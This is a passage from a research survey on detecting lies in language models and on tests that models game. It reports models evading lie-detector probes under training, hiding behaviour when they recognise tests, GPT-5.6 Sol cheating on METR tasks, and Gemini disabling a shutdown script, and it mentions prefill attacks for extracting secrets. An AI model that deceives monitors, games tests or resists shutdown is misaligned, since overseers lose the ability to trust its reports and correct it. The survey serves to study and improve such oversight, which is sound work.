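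They fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers, and tested them on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model whether it had lied. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a more varied mixture of lies eliminated the difference between trained and untrained types.

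A team that had tested its detector only on new examples of the types of lie used in training would have reported 0.95. In the earlier breakdown, almost all of the loss falls between the source and use.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted how well detectors transferred to new kinds of lie better than their own categories of lie did. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on cases where a model denied being able to make pictures out of text characters also helped to detect sandbagging at chess, where the model likewise does worse than it can. Detectors trained on other types of lie could hardly detect sandbagging, and training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

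The result applies to one way of training detectors. Hopkins and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to models with up to 27 billion parameters, using at most five passes through the data. Their experiments with a much larger model were inconclusive because that model detected lies almost perfectly before fine-tuning. The study also didn't test strategic deception during real use, which may be harder to detect than anything in the 12 settings.

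### Why the detectors may not have learned to recognise lies

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the model has no access to the cause of its own answer. When it justifies a starred answer, the process that writes the explanation may have no information about the star's influence. The model would then be making up a reason without hiding anything, and training it to report a lie would require information it doesn't have. This fits their finding that models are better at detecting lies when the prompt attributes the transcript to another AI. But they also suggest that a model may avoid breaking character when asked about its own behaviour, which would produce the same result.

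Another explanation is that some of the lies are reflexes. Smith and colleagues compare a stick insect, whose body misleads predators without any plan, with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, a learned habit is more likely.

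Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which let it keep using nationality without triggering the penalty. It may have been planning to mislead the monitor, or it may have learned a habit of describing some nationalities unfavourably. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

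The distinction matters for interpreting failed transfer because reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common inside a model. A detector could do badly on a benchmark of reflexive deception because it recognises only strategic deception, or do well and still miss every strategic lie. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases fail on strategic ones, because researchers have no clear examples of strategic deception.

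The remaining explanation is that pressure changed what the model believed. If a model sincerely adopts a publicist's beliefs in that role, its denial isn't a lie, and labeling it as one is wrong. A detector trained on such labels learns to detect a change in context. This would explain why training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play.

Systematic labelling errors could account for the main result. If most of the examples labelled as lies in one setting are really something else, a detector can match the labels by learning to recognise that setting, which will be useless elsewhere. Random errors can't account for the result, because they would also have lowered the score on the types of lie the detector was trained on, which reached 0.95. GPT-5's review may not have removed the systematic errors. Its instructions count omissions and misleading truths as lies, as well as false assertions.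 GPT-5 agreed with one human annotator on all the sycophancy cases but on only 70% of the unfaithful explanations, though these figures are rough because there were only about ten cases of each.

Better labels might therefore improve transfer, but the experiment can't show by how much. Even with correct labels, a detector might transfer badly if different kinds of lie share no internal signature.

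### Lies that come from training

The lies in these settings mostly come from prompts, but a model might also learn during training to hide something. Researchers can imitate this with model organisms, though a model organism that makes false statements isn't necessarily lying. It may have come to believe them, or it may have learned to give a certain reply without any belief about whether it is true. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

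Many of those organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even before anyone trains it to lie. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, it claimed to have them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A researcher who trusts Llama's answers about itself could therefore mislabel many honest denials as lies.

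Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new organisms from the two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. One organism assumes the user is a woman. When she asks for a French translation of a sentence about her trip to the bakery, it uses feminine word endings, but when she asks directly whether it knows her gender, it answers that it doesn't. On translation and other tasks outside the training data that could reveal the assumption, the gender organisms acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. Another organism does badly on mathematics questions in English, and its plan to do so appeared in its reasoning on 94% of new questions.

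They compared these trained lies with prompted lies from the same base models. For the prompted lies, a model received a trivia question that it could answer correctly and one of 64 prompts that encouraged lying in different ways. The detectors that don't read reasoning did much worse on the trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
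|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All the accuracies are medians. Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector for each organism, so the drop isn't just the result of using an old detector on a changed model.

Part of the drop comes from the alarm threshold. The Apollo-style probe still ranks a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance because the threshold was set using ordinary chat. For any detector with an AUROC of 0.75, some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65. But finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the new lies, which a developer looking for an unknown hidden behaviour wouldn't have.

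The comparison also changes two things at once, because the organisms tell a different kind of lie and have a different reason to tell it. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues gave one of the base models the gender secret through a prompt. The Apollo-style probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even when the model has had no special training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training causes its failure on the organisms. This test covers only one secret and one base model.

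### A judge that can read the reasoning

The chain-of-thought judge did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 on the prompted lies for the two base models. But part of the judge's success comes from how the test was built. To make sure their organisms were lying, Cooney and colleagues discarded every answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. The remaining lies all came with text that could reveal them, much like a benchmark on which the imagined detector of explicit admissions does well.

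In the gender example, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, so the judge only has to notice that the answer contradicts the reasoning. The test excludes lies where the model didn't write down what it believed, a bias that Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. The translation task provides separate evidence that the organisms hold the belief, but it doesn't add the excluded answers back to the test.

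The results on prompted lies show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Four of the 31 models in that experiment, Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, don't write out their reasoning before answering. For these four, the judge's balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo-style probe's was between 0.74 and 0.84.

Smith and colleagues had warned about this way of labelling lies a few months earlier. They accept it for current models, whose most sophisticated deception still depends on written reasoning. Future models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down, or may write their reasoning in a form that people can't read. If researchers rely only on the written reasoning, they will label every lie it doesn't reveal as honest. Their benchmark then can't show whether a detector catches lies in general or only those the model admits in its reasoning.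 It would even penalise a detector for catching the other lies, because each would count as a false alarm.

### Better results with more capable models

Some of Cooney and colleagues' results are more encouraging. They prompted 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters to lie, and all four types of detector tended to do better on the more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is the opposite of the trend that Wang and colleagues' result could have suggested, when probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The older models without written reasoning partly explain the trend for the judge, but they can't explain the trends for the other detectors.

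Cooney and colleagues think that more capable models may represent their own honesty in a way that is easier to read. But they measured this trend only on prompted lies, and it could differ for lies that come from training. Even on prompted lies, the best detector that reads one layer of activations reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models. They consider this too low to support a claim such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal". A detector too weak to support such a claim could still help auditors decide where to look.

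Asking a model whether its own statements are true is often an effective way to detect lies. Wang and colleagues tested detectors in five settings without giving them labelled examples from those settings. Showing models their own statements and asking whether they were true gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the models to confess deception in unrelated situations raised the average to 0.88, while probes for true and false statements did worse than prompting. Fine-tuning therefore looks somewhat more promising here than in the study by Hopkins and colleagues, perhaps because Wang's models were trained to be honest rather than to classify particular kinds of lie.

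Hopkins and colleagues got even better results by prompting Qwen3-235B to detect its own lies, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But GPT-5 supplied the labels, so the score may partly reflect how similarly the two models classify lies. In some settings, the transcript also includes an explicit instruction to lie, which makes detection trivial for a judge that can see it.

### The Aletheia competition

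In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest*. The organisers had used a public call, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, to recruit outside groups that would build datasets of lies that models produce themselves. The teams tested their detectors on two validation sets, called Iris and Notus, with models from three families. EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published a comparison of its methods with the organisers' baselines. Averaged over the three families, some of the AUROCs were:

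| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' prompted judge | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' follow-up probe | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| EleutherAI, transcript only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, with access to the model's internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The organisers' judge was nearly perfect on Iris but barely better than chance on Notus, so a competition that used only Iris would have made lie detection look almost solved. The follow-up probe's results also varied widely, which its average doesn't show. For the Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.99 on Iris and 0.48 on Notus.

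EleutherAI's transcript-only method uses a small judge model with 9 billion parameters to check models with up to 120 billion. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, which strips out persuasive wording, and decides whether any of the claims is false or misleading. It decides twice, with the options "honest" and "deceptive" in opposite orders, so that a preference for one position cancels out.

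On the last day, another team passed EleutherAI with AUROCs of about 0.95 from transcripts alone and 0.97 with access to the model. Its method included a fine-tuned model. These validation scores may be somewhat too high because teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes. The final ranking depends on a hidden test set.

The probes EleutherAI trained were much less reliable, so its final entry used only one, and only when the transcript involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. After the competition, EleutherAI ran five of its probes on 28 datasets covering many kinds of deception. Each did very well on some datasets but significantly below chance on at least one, where it gave lies lower scores than honest answers.

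The judge may have succeeded more through general knowledge than by recognising lies. EleutherAI tested this with 120 trivia questions. A Gemma model had answered 60 correctly in all five attempts and the other 60 wrongly every time. EleutherAI paired every question with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest, but its wording did not show which.

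Three judges still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question correctly was an even better predictor of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions. When EleutherAI compared only questions the judge could answer correctly, or only questions it couldn't, the judge's lie detection was indistinguishable from chance.

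This shortcut works for trivia and may work for many of the competition's lies, since most of the examples in the development data are false statements about well-known facts. It offers little help when a model lies about something the judge cannot know, such as the model's own goals or a result only the model has worked out.

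## When the system being tested responds to the test

The detectors in those comparisons failed on new kinds of lie even though nobody had trained the models to evade them. A proxy can also fail because the model responds to it, even if no researcher overfits anything. Training may shape a model to satisfy the measure, or a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Training with a lie detector

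Developers might use lie detectors in training because the people who rate a model's answers often can't tell when it is lying, and experts who can are too expensive to check everything. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests a compromise called SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors). A probe scores every answer, experts review the answers it flags, and cheaper raters judge the rest. A model trained on these judgements may learn to tell lies that the probe misses.

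They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's internal log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of the examples. For the rest, they used a formula in place of human raters. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe missed was worth 2, and a lie that it flagged was worth −1. The chance that raters preferred the lie was

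P(lie preferred) = exp(*R*_lie) / (exp(*R*_lie) + exp(*R*_truth))

A missed lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie did so 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for flagged lies, but the formula gives 12%.)

They compared two ways of training on these preferences. With GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers of its own to each question, and training favours those that a reward model scores highest. With DPO (direct preference optimisation), the model learns from the fixed pairs and never tries out its own answers. These are the results for three of the trained models on 100 questions:

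| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Comparisons won by lies | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The third column follows from the formula. With the weakest probe, lies lost 62% of the comparisons, but the GRPO model ended up lying in 93% of its answers. A lie picked at random would have received an average reward of 0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2 = 0.29, much less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth. A lie received more than the truth only if the probe missed it, and almost all of this model's answers scored below the alarm threshold.

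GRPO models switched abruptly from honesty to deception, lying in over 85% of their answers once the probe's true-positive rate (the share of lies it caught) fell below about 70% to 75%. DPO models became more deceptive gradually, and they lied in under 25% of their answers at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic.

The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, also mattered for GRPO. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a model trained with a weak penalty gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, while a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. The penalty's strength mattered much less when the probe caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference to DPO. Cundy and Gleave doubt that large developers could use such a strong penalty, because modern training of reasoning models relies on increasingly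 weak ones.

A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at a given detection rate. In Gao's experiments, better reward models had delayed the decline in quality. Here the preferences favour undetected lies, so a reward model that predicts those preferences more accurately gives the model being trained a stronger incentive to deceive.

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that SOLiD doesn't remove this incentive. The models that ended up honest did so because training didn't reach the behaviour with the highest reward, and a stronger optimiser might reach it. The starting models had also already been trained to be honest, and every comparison paired a truthful answer with a lie, which is rare in real preference data.

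SOLiD uses the probe only to label preferences, which puts less direct pressure on the model than penalising it every time a monitor raises an alarm. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. The chain of thought then changed so that the monitor no longer detected such plans. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case in which alarms fall to zero while many of the lies remain.

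### Larger models and mismatched detectors

A larger model may be easier for a probe to read, but it may also be better at exploiting the probe's mistakes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests which effect is stronger by repeating the GRPO-style experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point, a KL divergence of 0.15.

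With a probe that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only for probes that caught at least 80% of lies. Larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly when the probe was weak, but larger language models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, and this seems to have outweighed the effect.

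The result is encouraging, though 14% is still one answer in seven. It also applies to a fixed amount of optimisation. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that very aggressive training might go beyond a KL divergence of 0.15, but they cite a published training run that ended at 0.075. They ran few experiments on the largest model and didn't test reasoning models.

Those experiments trained the probe on the same kind of data as the language model. In practice, a developer may have no labelled lies for a new task and have to borrow a probe from another one. The Hollinsworth team compared probes that each caught 90% of lies on the new task:

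| Model | Honest answers flagged, matching probe | Honest answers flagged, borrowed probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

With the matching probe, experts would have to review 1,900 out of 100,000 honest Qwen answers, compared with at least 43,000 with a borrowed one. At 43,000, SOLiD saves little compared with having experts check everything. A mismatch can arise even within one task. When the probe had learned from other models' text and an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained on its own answers, the probe flagged more than half of Llama's honest answers at high detection rates.

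The borrowed probes didn't make the trained models more deceptive, so the harm in this comparison was a higher cost. But the comparison holds the detection rate on the new task at 90%, and a developer couldn't measure that rate without labelled lies from the task. If the developer kept the old alarm threshold, the probe might miss many lies, the condition under which GRPO produced deceptive models.

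A cheaper version of SOLiD rejects every flagged answer without asking an expert. It worked about as well as the original, with undetected lies in roughly 10% to 20% of answers when the probe caught at least 90% of lies. FAR.AI warns in its summary that too many false alarms would undermine this version, because it also penalises honest answers. But in the paper's one test of this, results didn't get worse even when the probe flagged up to about half of the honest answers.

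### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

A model can also distort a measure it was not trained against. It may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test can then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published report on testing the model. One test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while logging was switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 had acted unethically in about 11% of cases. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of cases it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

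Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. One way to find such a representation is to give the model two nearly identical prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a vector that roughly represents fiction as opposed to reality. The researchers pushed the activations away from this vector at every token and ran the scenarios again. They tried four vectors of this kind and ten from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separately labelled features.

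All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, at rates of up to 8% or 9%. In its summary, Google DeepMind says that the model did misbehave at a rate of roughly 8%, and that the original tests had measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

That figure is the highest of 14 results, most of which were 0% or between 1% and 5%, and isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic also tuned the strength of the interventions to make their effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. Picking the highest result exaggerates the effect, much as a benchmark exaggerates the quality of its top scorer. But the figure could also be too low, because the interventions may not have removed all of the model's awareness.

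### Whether the intervention caused the misbehaviour

The DeepMind team also suggests that the intervention itself might have produced the bad behaviour. The vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, and Sonnet 4.5 might never have misbehaved on its own. The team doubts that this happened here but thinks it is important to check.

As a check, Anthropic's researchers pushed the model along ten randomly chosen features with the same strength as the other features. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that a strong disturbance alone doesn't make the model misbehave. But the researchers didn't match the strength of the random features to that of the vectors from pairs of prompts, one of which DeepMind describes as the best method.

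The random features also can't show whether a vector mixes awareness with ethics. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule this out, but considers it less likely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad behaviour. In one case, though, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without the intervention. Anthropic suggests the intervention may have weakened the model's reasoning.

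The researchers also repeated the experiment on other tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical opportunities | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

If the vectors simply made the model unethical, the figure in the last row should probably have risen too, although the financial scenarios may offer less temptation. Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research in over 40% of cases, so suppressing awareness removed only a small part of the newer model's improvement. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more when the researchers suppressed its awareness, in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that training improved the model's behavior partly by making it more aware of tests and partly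 in ways unrelated to awareness.

Anthropic's team also checked 1,000 answers from the earlier version without intervening on the model. After excluding answers that mentioned testing, they found that the awareness-related features were slightly more active when the model behaved well. This makes it more plausible that the features matter in normal operation, but the relation was weak, and a feature that mixed awareness with ethics would also produce it.

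These results don't establish that the model was trying to deceive its testers. DeepMind describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, but Anthropic points out that recognising a test could remind a model of its ethical principles. This is adversarial Goodhart only if the model was acting on aims of its own, but the measured rate is misleading in both cases. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tested the same model independently, also couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

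### Awareness can raise or lower a score

A simpler way to study awareness is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. This avoids relying on an internal vector that may represent something other than awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models this way in a programming environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

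The post describes itself as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The added sentence may also have hinted at which behaviour the testers wanted. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable weaknesses, so its very low cheating rate on obvious temptations may not carry over to less obvious ones.

In one test, OpenAI found that awareness made models look less safe than they are, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language press report. People usually worry that awareness makes a model look safer. In a study published that November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real uses of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned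 an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, and a model that mistakes a warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

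Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. They also didn't assign the models' guesses at random, so some scenarios may have been both easier to misread and harder to pass. Still, given the study, it is risky to treat a test result as a lower limit on misbehaviour. Even if a developer knows that a model recognised a test, they can't tell from that alone whether the model's score is too high or too low.

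### Three estimates from one set of results

A model can also respond to a test by exploiting it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time.

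GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
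|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

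Each treatment relies on a doubtful assumption. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, and the tasks on which a model cheats are unlikely to be a random sample. All three estimates also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, because undetected cheating would count as success even under METR's normal rule.

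METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which treatment is right. To judge the model's abilities, METR turned to other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

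METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's chain of thought, since such training would have pressured the model to conceal its intentions. If a future model showed far less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because training might have taught the model to evade monitoring. Outside testers who see only the finished model couldn't distinguish such evasion from a real improvement.

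### Evaluation awareness in the 2026 system cards

One way developers have dealt with models' awareness of being tested is to withhold results. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller relative of Sonnet 4.5, from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model often recognised the scenarios, so its behaviour in them probably wasn't representative of real situations.

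In February 2026, Anthropic devoted a section of the Claude Opus 4.6 card to suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. It applied the technique to tests of misconduct, deception, sycophancy and biology questions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main finding, that suppression made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful instructions from a system prompt. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, it would make the same check in real life, and the score without suppression would be right. The blogger thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which explanation is true.

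A model's awareness of being tested is difficult to measure. The simplest proxy is how often the model mentions being in a test, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. In May 2026, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned testing more often than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong.

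Later cards therefore rely more on the model's internals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that awareness of being tested had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published the same month, introduced more detailed measurements because this awareness didn't always appear in the models' text.

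The card for Mythos 5.2 includes one such measurement. An AI investigator examines the model's internal states during an audit, and a judge rates how strongly the model's awareness of being tested is connected to a concrete choice. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

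The missing information could greatly change the estimated rate of misbehaviour. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds one case of misbehaviour, and awareness of being tested influenced 43 of the others. If that awareness never affected whether the model misbehaved, the rate is 1%. Leaving out the 43 transcripts gives one in 57, or about 1.8%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all 43, the rate without it would be 44%. The modest effects found in Sonnet 5 make 44% very unlikely, but they come from a different model.

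## Whether measured tasks should guide safety research

Evaluation awareness and cheating can spoil even a careful test, so it is reasonable to ask whether safety researchers should organise their work around measured tasks at all. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind thinks they should, and argues for it in the same essay that warns about Goodhart's law. Its argument runs as follows:

- Researchers easily fool themselves into thinking that they are making progress.
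- They can't test their real goal, which concerns AI systems that don't exist yet.
- Tasks on current models can show them when they are wrong.
- Every project should therefore have to succeed on a proxy task tied to a stated goal, its North Star.

The team judges a proposed task by asking whether success would make researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the North Star. Researchers can also start without a task, follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task on which their findings make a difference. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a change on a model's behaviour. If they can't find one, the team advises them to extend the period at most once and then move on.

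### How a task can correct a mistake

In one investigation, the team studied a model that resisted shutdown. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that requesting the next one would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

Gemini's chain of thought suggested that it resisted out of confusion rather than self-preservation, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. The researchers tested this by stating in the prompt which instruction took priority, and Gemini then always complied. The explanation doesn't cover every model, however. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt.

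Measured tasks can also help researchers rule out methods. In a project that the team supervised, two researchers tried, without changing the training examples, to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in all of them. Several ideas failed before they succeeded by removing the activation directions that represented the unwanted concept.

A commenter on the essay doubts that ordinary current models are the best stand-ins for future ones. One of the most effective ways to extract a secret from a current model is a prefill attack, in which researchers write the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The commenter expects this to work less well as models learn to watch for it, and would rather test methods on model organisms that know about such attacks. One of the essay's authors replied that behaviour in real models is a better proxy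 where it exists, but accepted model organisms for testing one narrow property. The choice matters because prefilling could beat other methods on ordinary models but lose to them on the model organisms, and experiments on current models can't settle which ranking will hold later.

### The score for sparse autoencoders

The team's main evidence that researchers fool themselves comes from its own work in 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool that supplied some of the features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. An SAE rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for a concept that people can recognise. In the basic design, the SAE turns a list of activations *h* into features *f*, and then turns the features into a reconstruction *ĥ*:

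*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. A larger *λ* gives sparser features but a worse reconstruction, so researchers compared designs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity.

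A common measure of how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activations is the "loss recovered". Suppose a model's average prediction error is 3.0. It rises to 10 if researchers delete one layer's activations, and to 3.2 if they replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers (10 − 3.2)/(10 − 3), or 97%, of the loss. A new design that lowers the error to 3.1 at the same sparsity recovers 99%.

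Google DeepMind found sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs that improved reconstruction scores, but didn't know what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let them do. The score is also an average, so an SAE could miss a concept that appears once in 100,000 passages and still score almost the same. The team noticed that larger SAEs picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error wasn't just noise.

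The team learned more from concrete tasks. It had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would hold up better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, because its features were supposed to be interpretable. This prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things that researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model knows facts about a person or place. They also helped uncover the hidden goal in the model organism described earlier. The team would have expected SAEs to make the Sonnet 4.5 audit easier too, but they did no better there than vectors from pairs of prompts.

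The team concluded that SAEs are good for exploration, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it. It then gave SAEs a lower priority. The essay gives no figures for these tests and mentions one exception, a study in which SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though not on English-only data.

This case supports only part of the team's argument. Reconstruction error was already an objective measure, and researchers kept improving it, but it had no known connection to anything they wanted to do with an SAE. The case is good evidence that a measure needs a link to a goal, but it also shows that researchers can fool themselves even when they have a measure. It isn't clearly a Goodhart effect, because nobody had shown that better reconstruction predicted usefulness before researchers began to optimise for it.

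### Discoveries that nobody planned

A commenter on the essay objects to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter thinks it is nearly impossible to know in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. A scientist who considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years might never have started such work.

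Google DeepMind accepts that undirected work may produce the most important insights, and its researchers disagree about how much of it the field needs. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and argues that the hard part is knowing which ideas are worth persisting with.

Suppose one idea in 20 is great and each takes a year to pay off. A researcher who gives every idea a full year will need 10.5 years on average to succeed. With a two-week limit, they could try all 20 in 40 weeks, but they would recognise the great idea only if it showed some promise in its first two weeks. We can't estimate how often that happens from the examples of Newton and Darwin, because we remember few of the people who persisted with ideas that failed.

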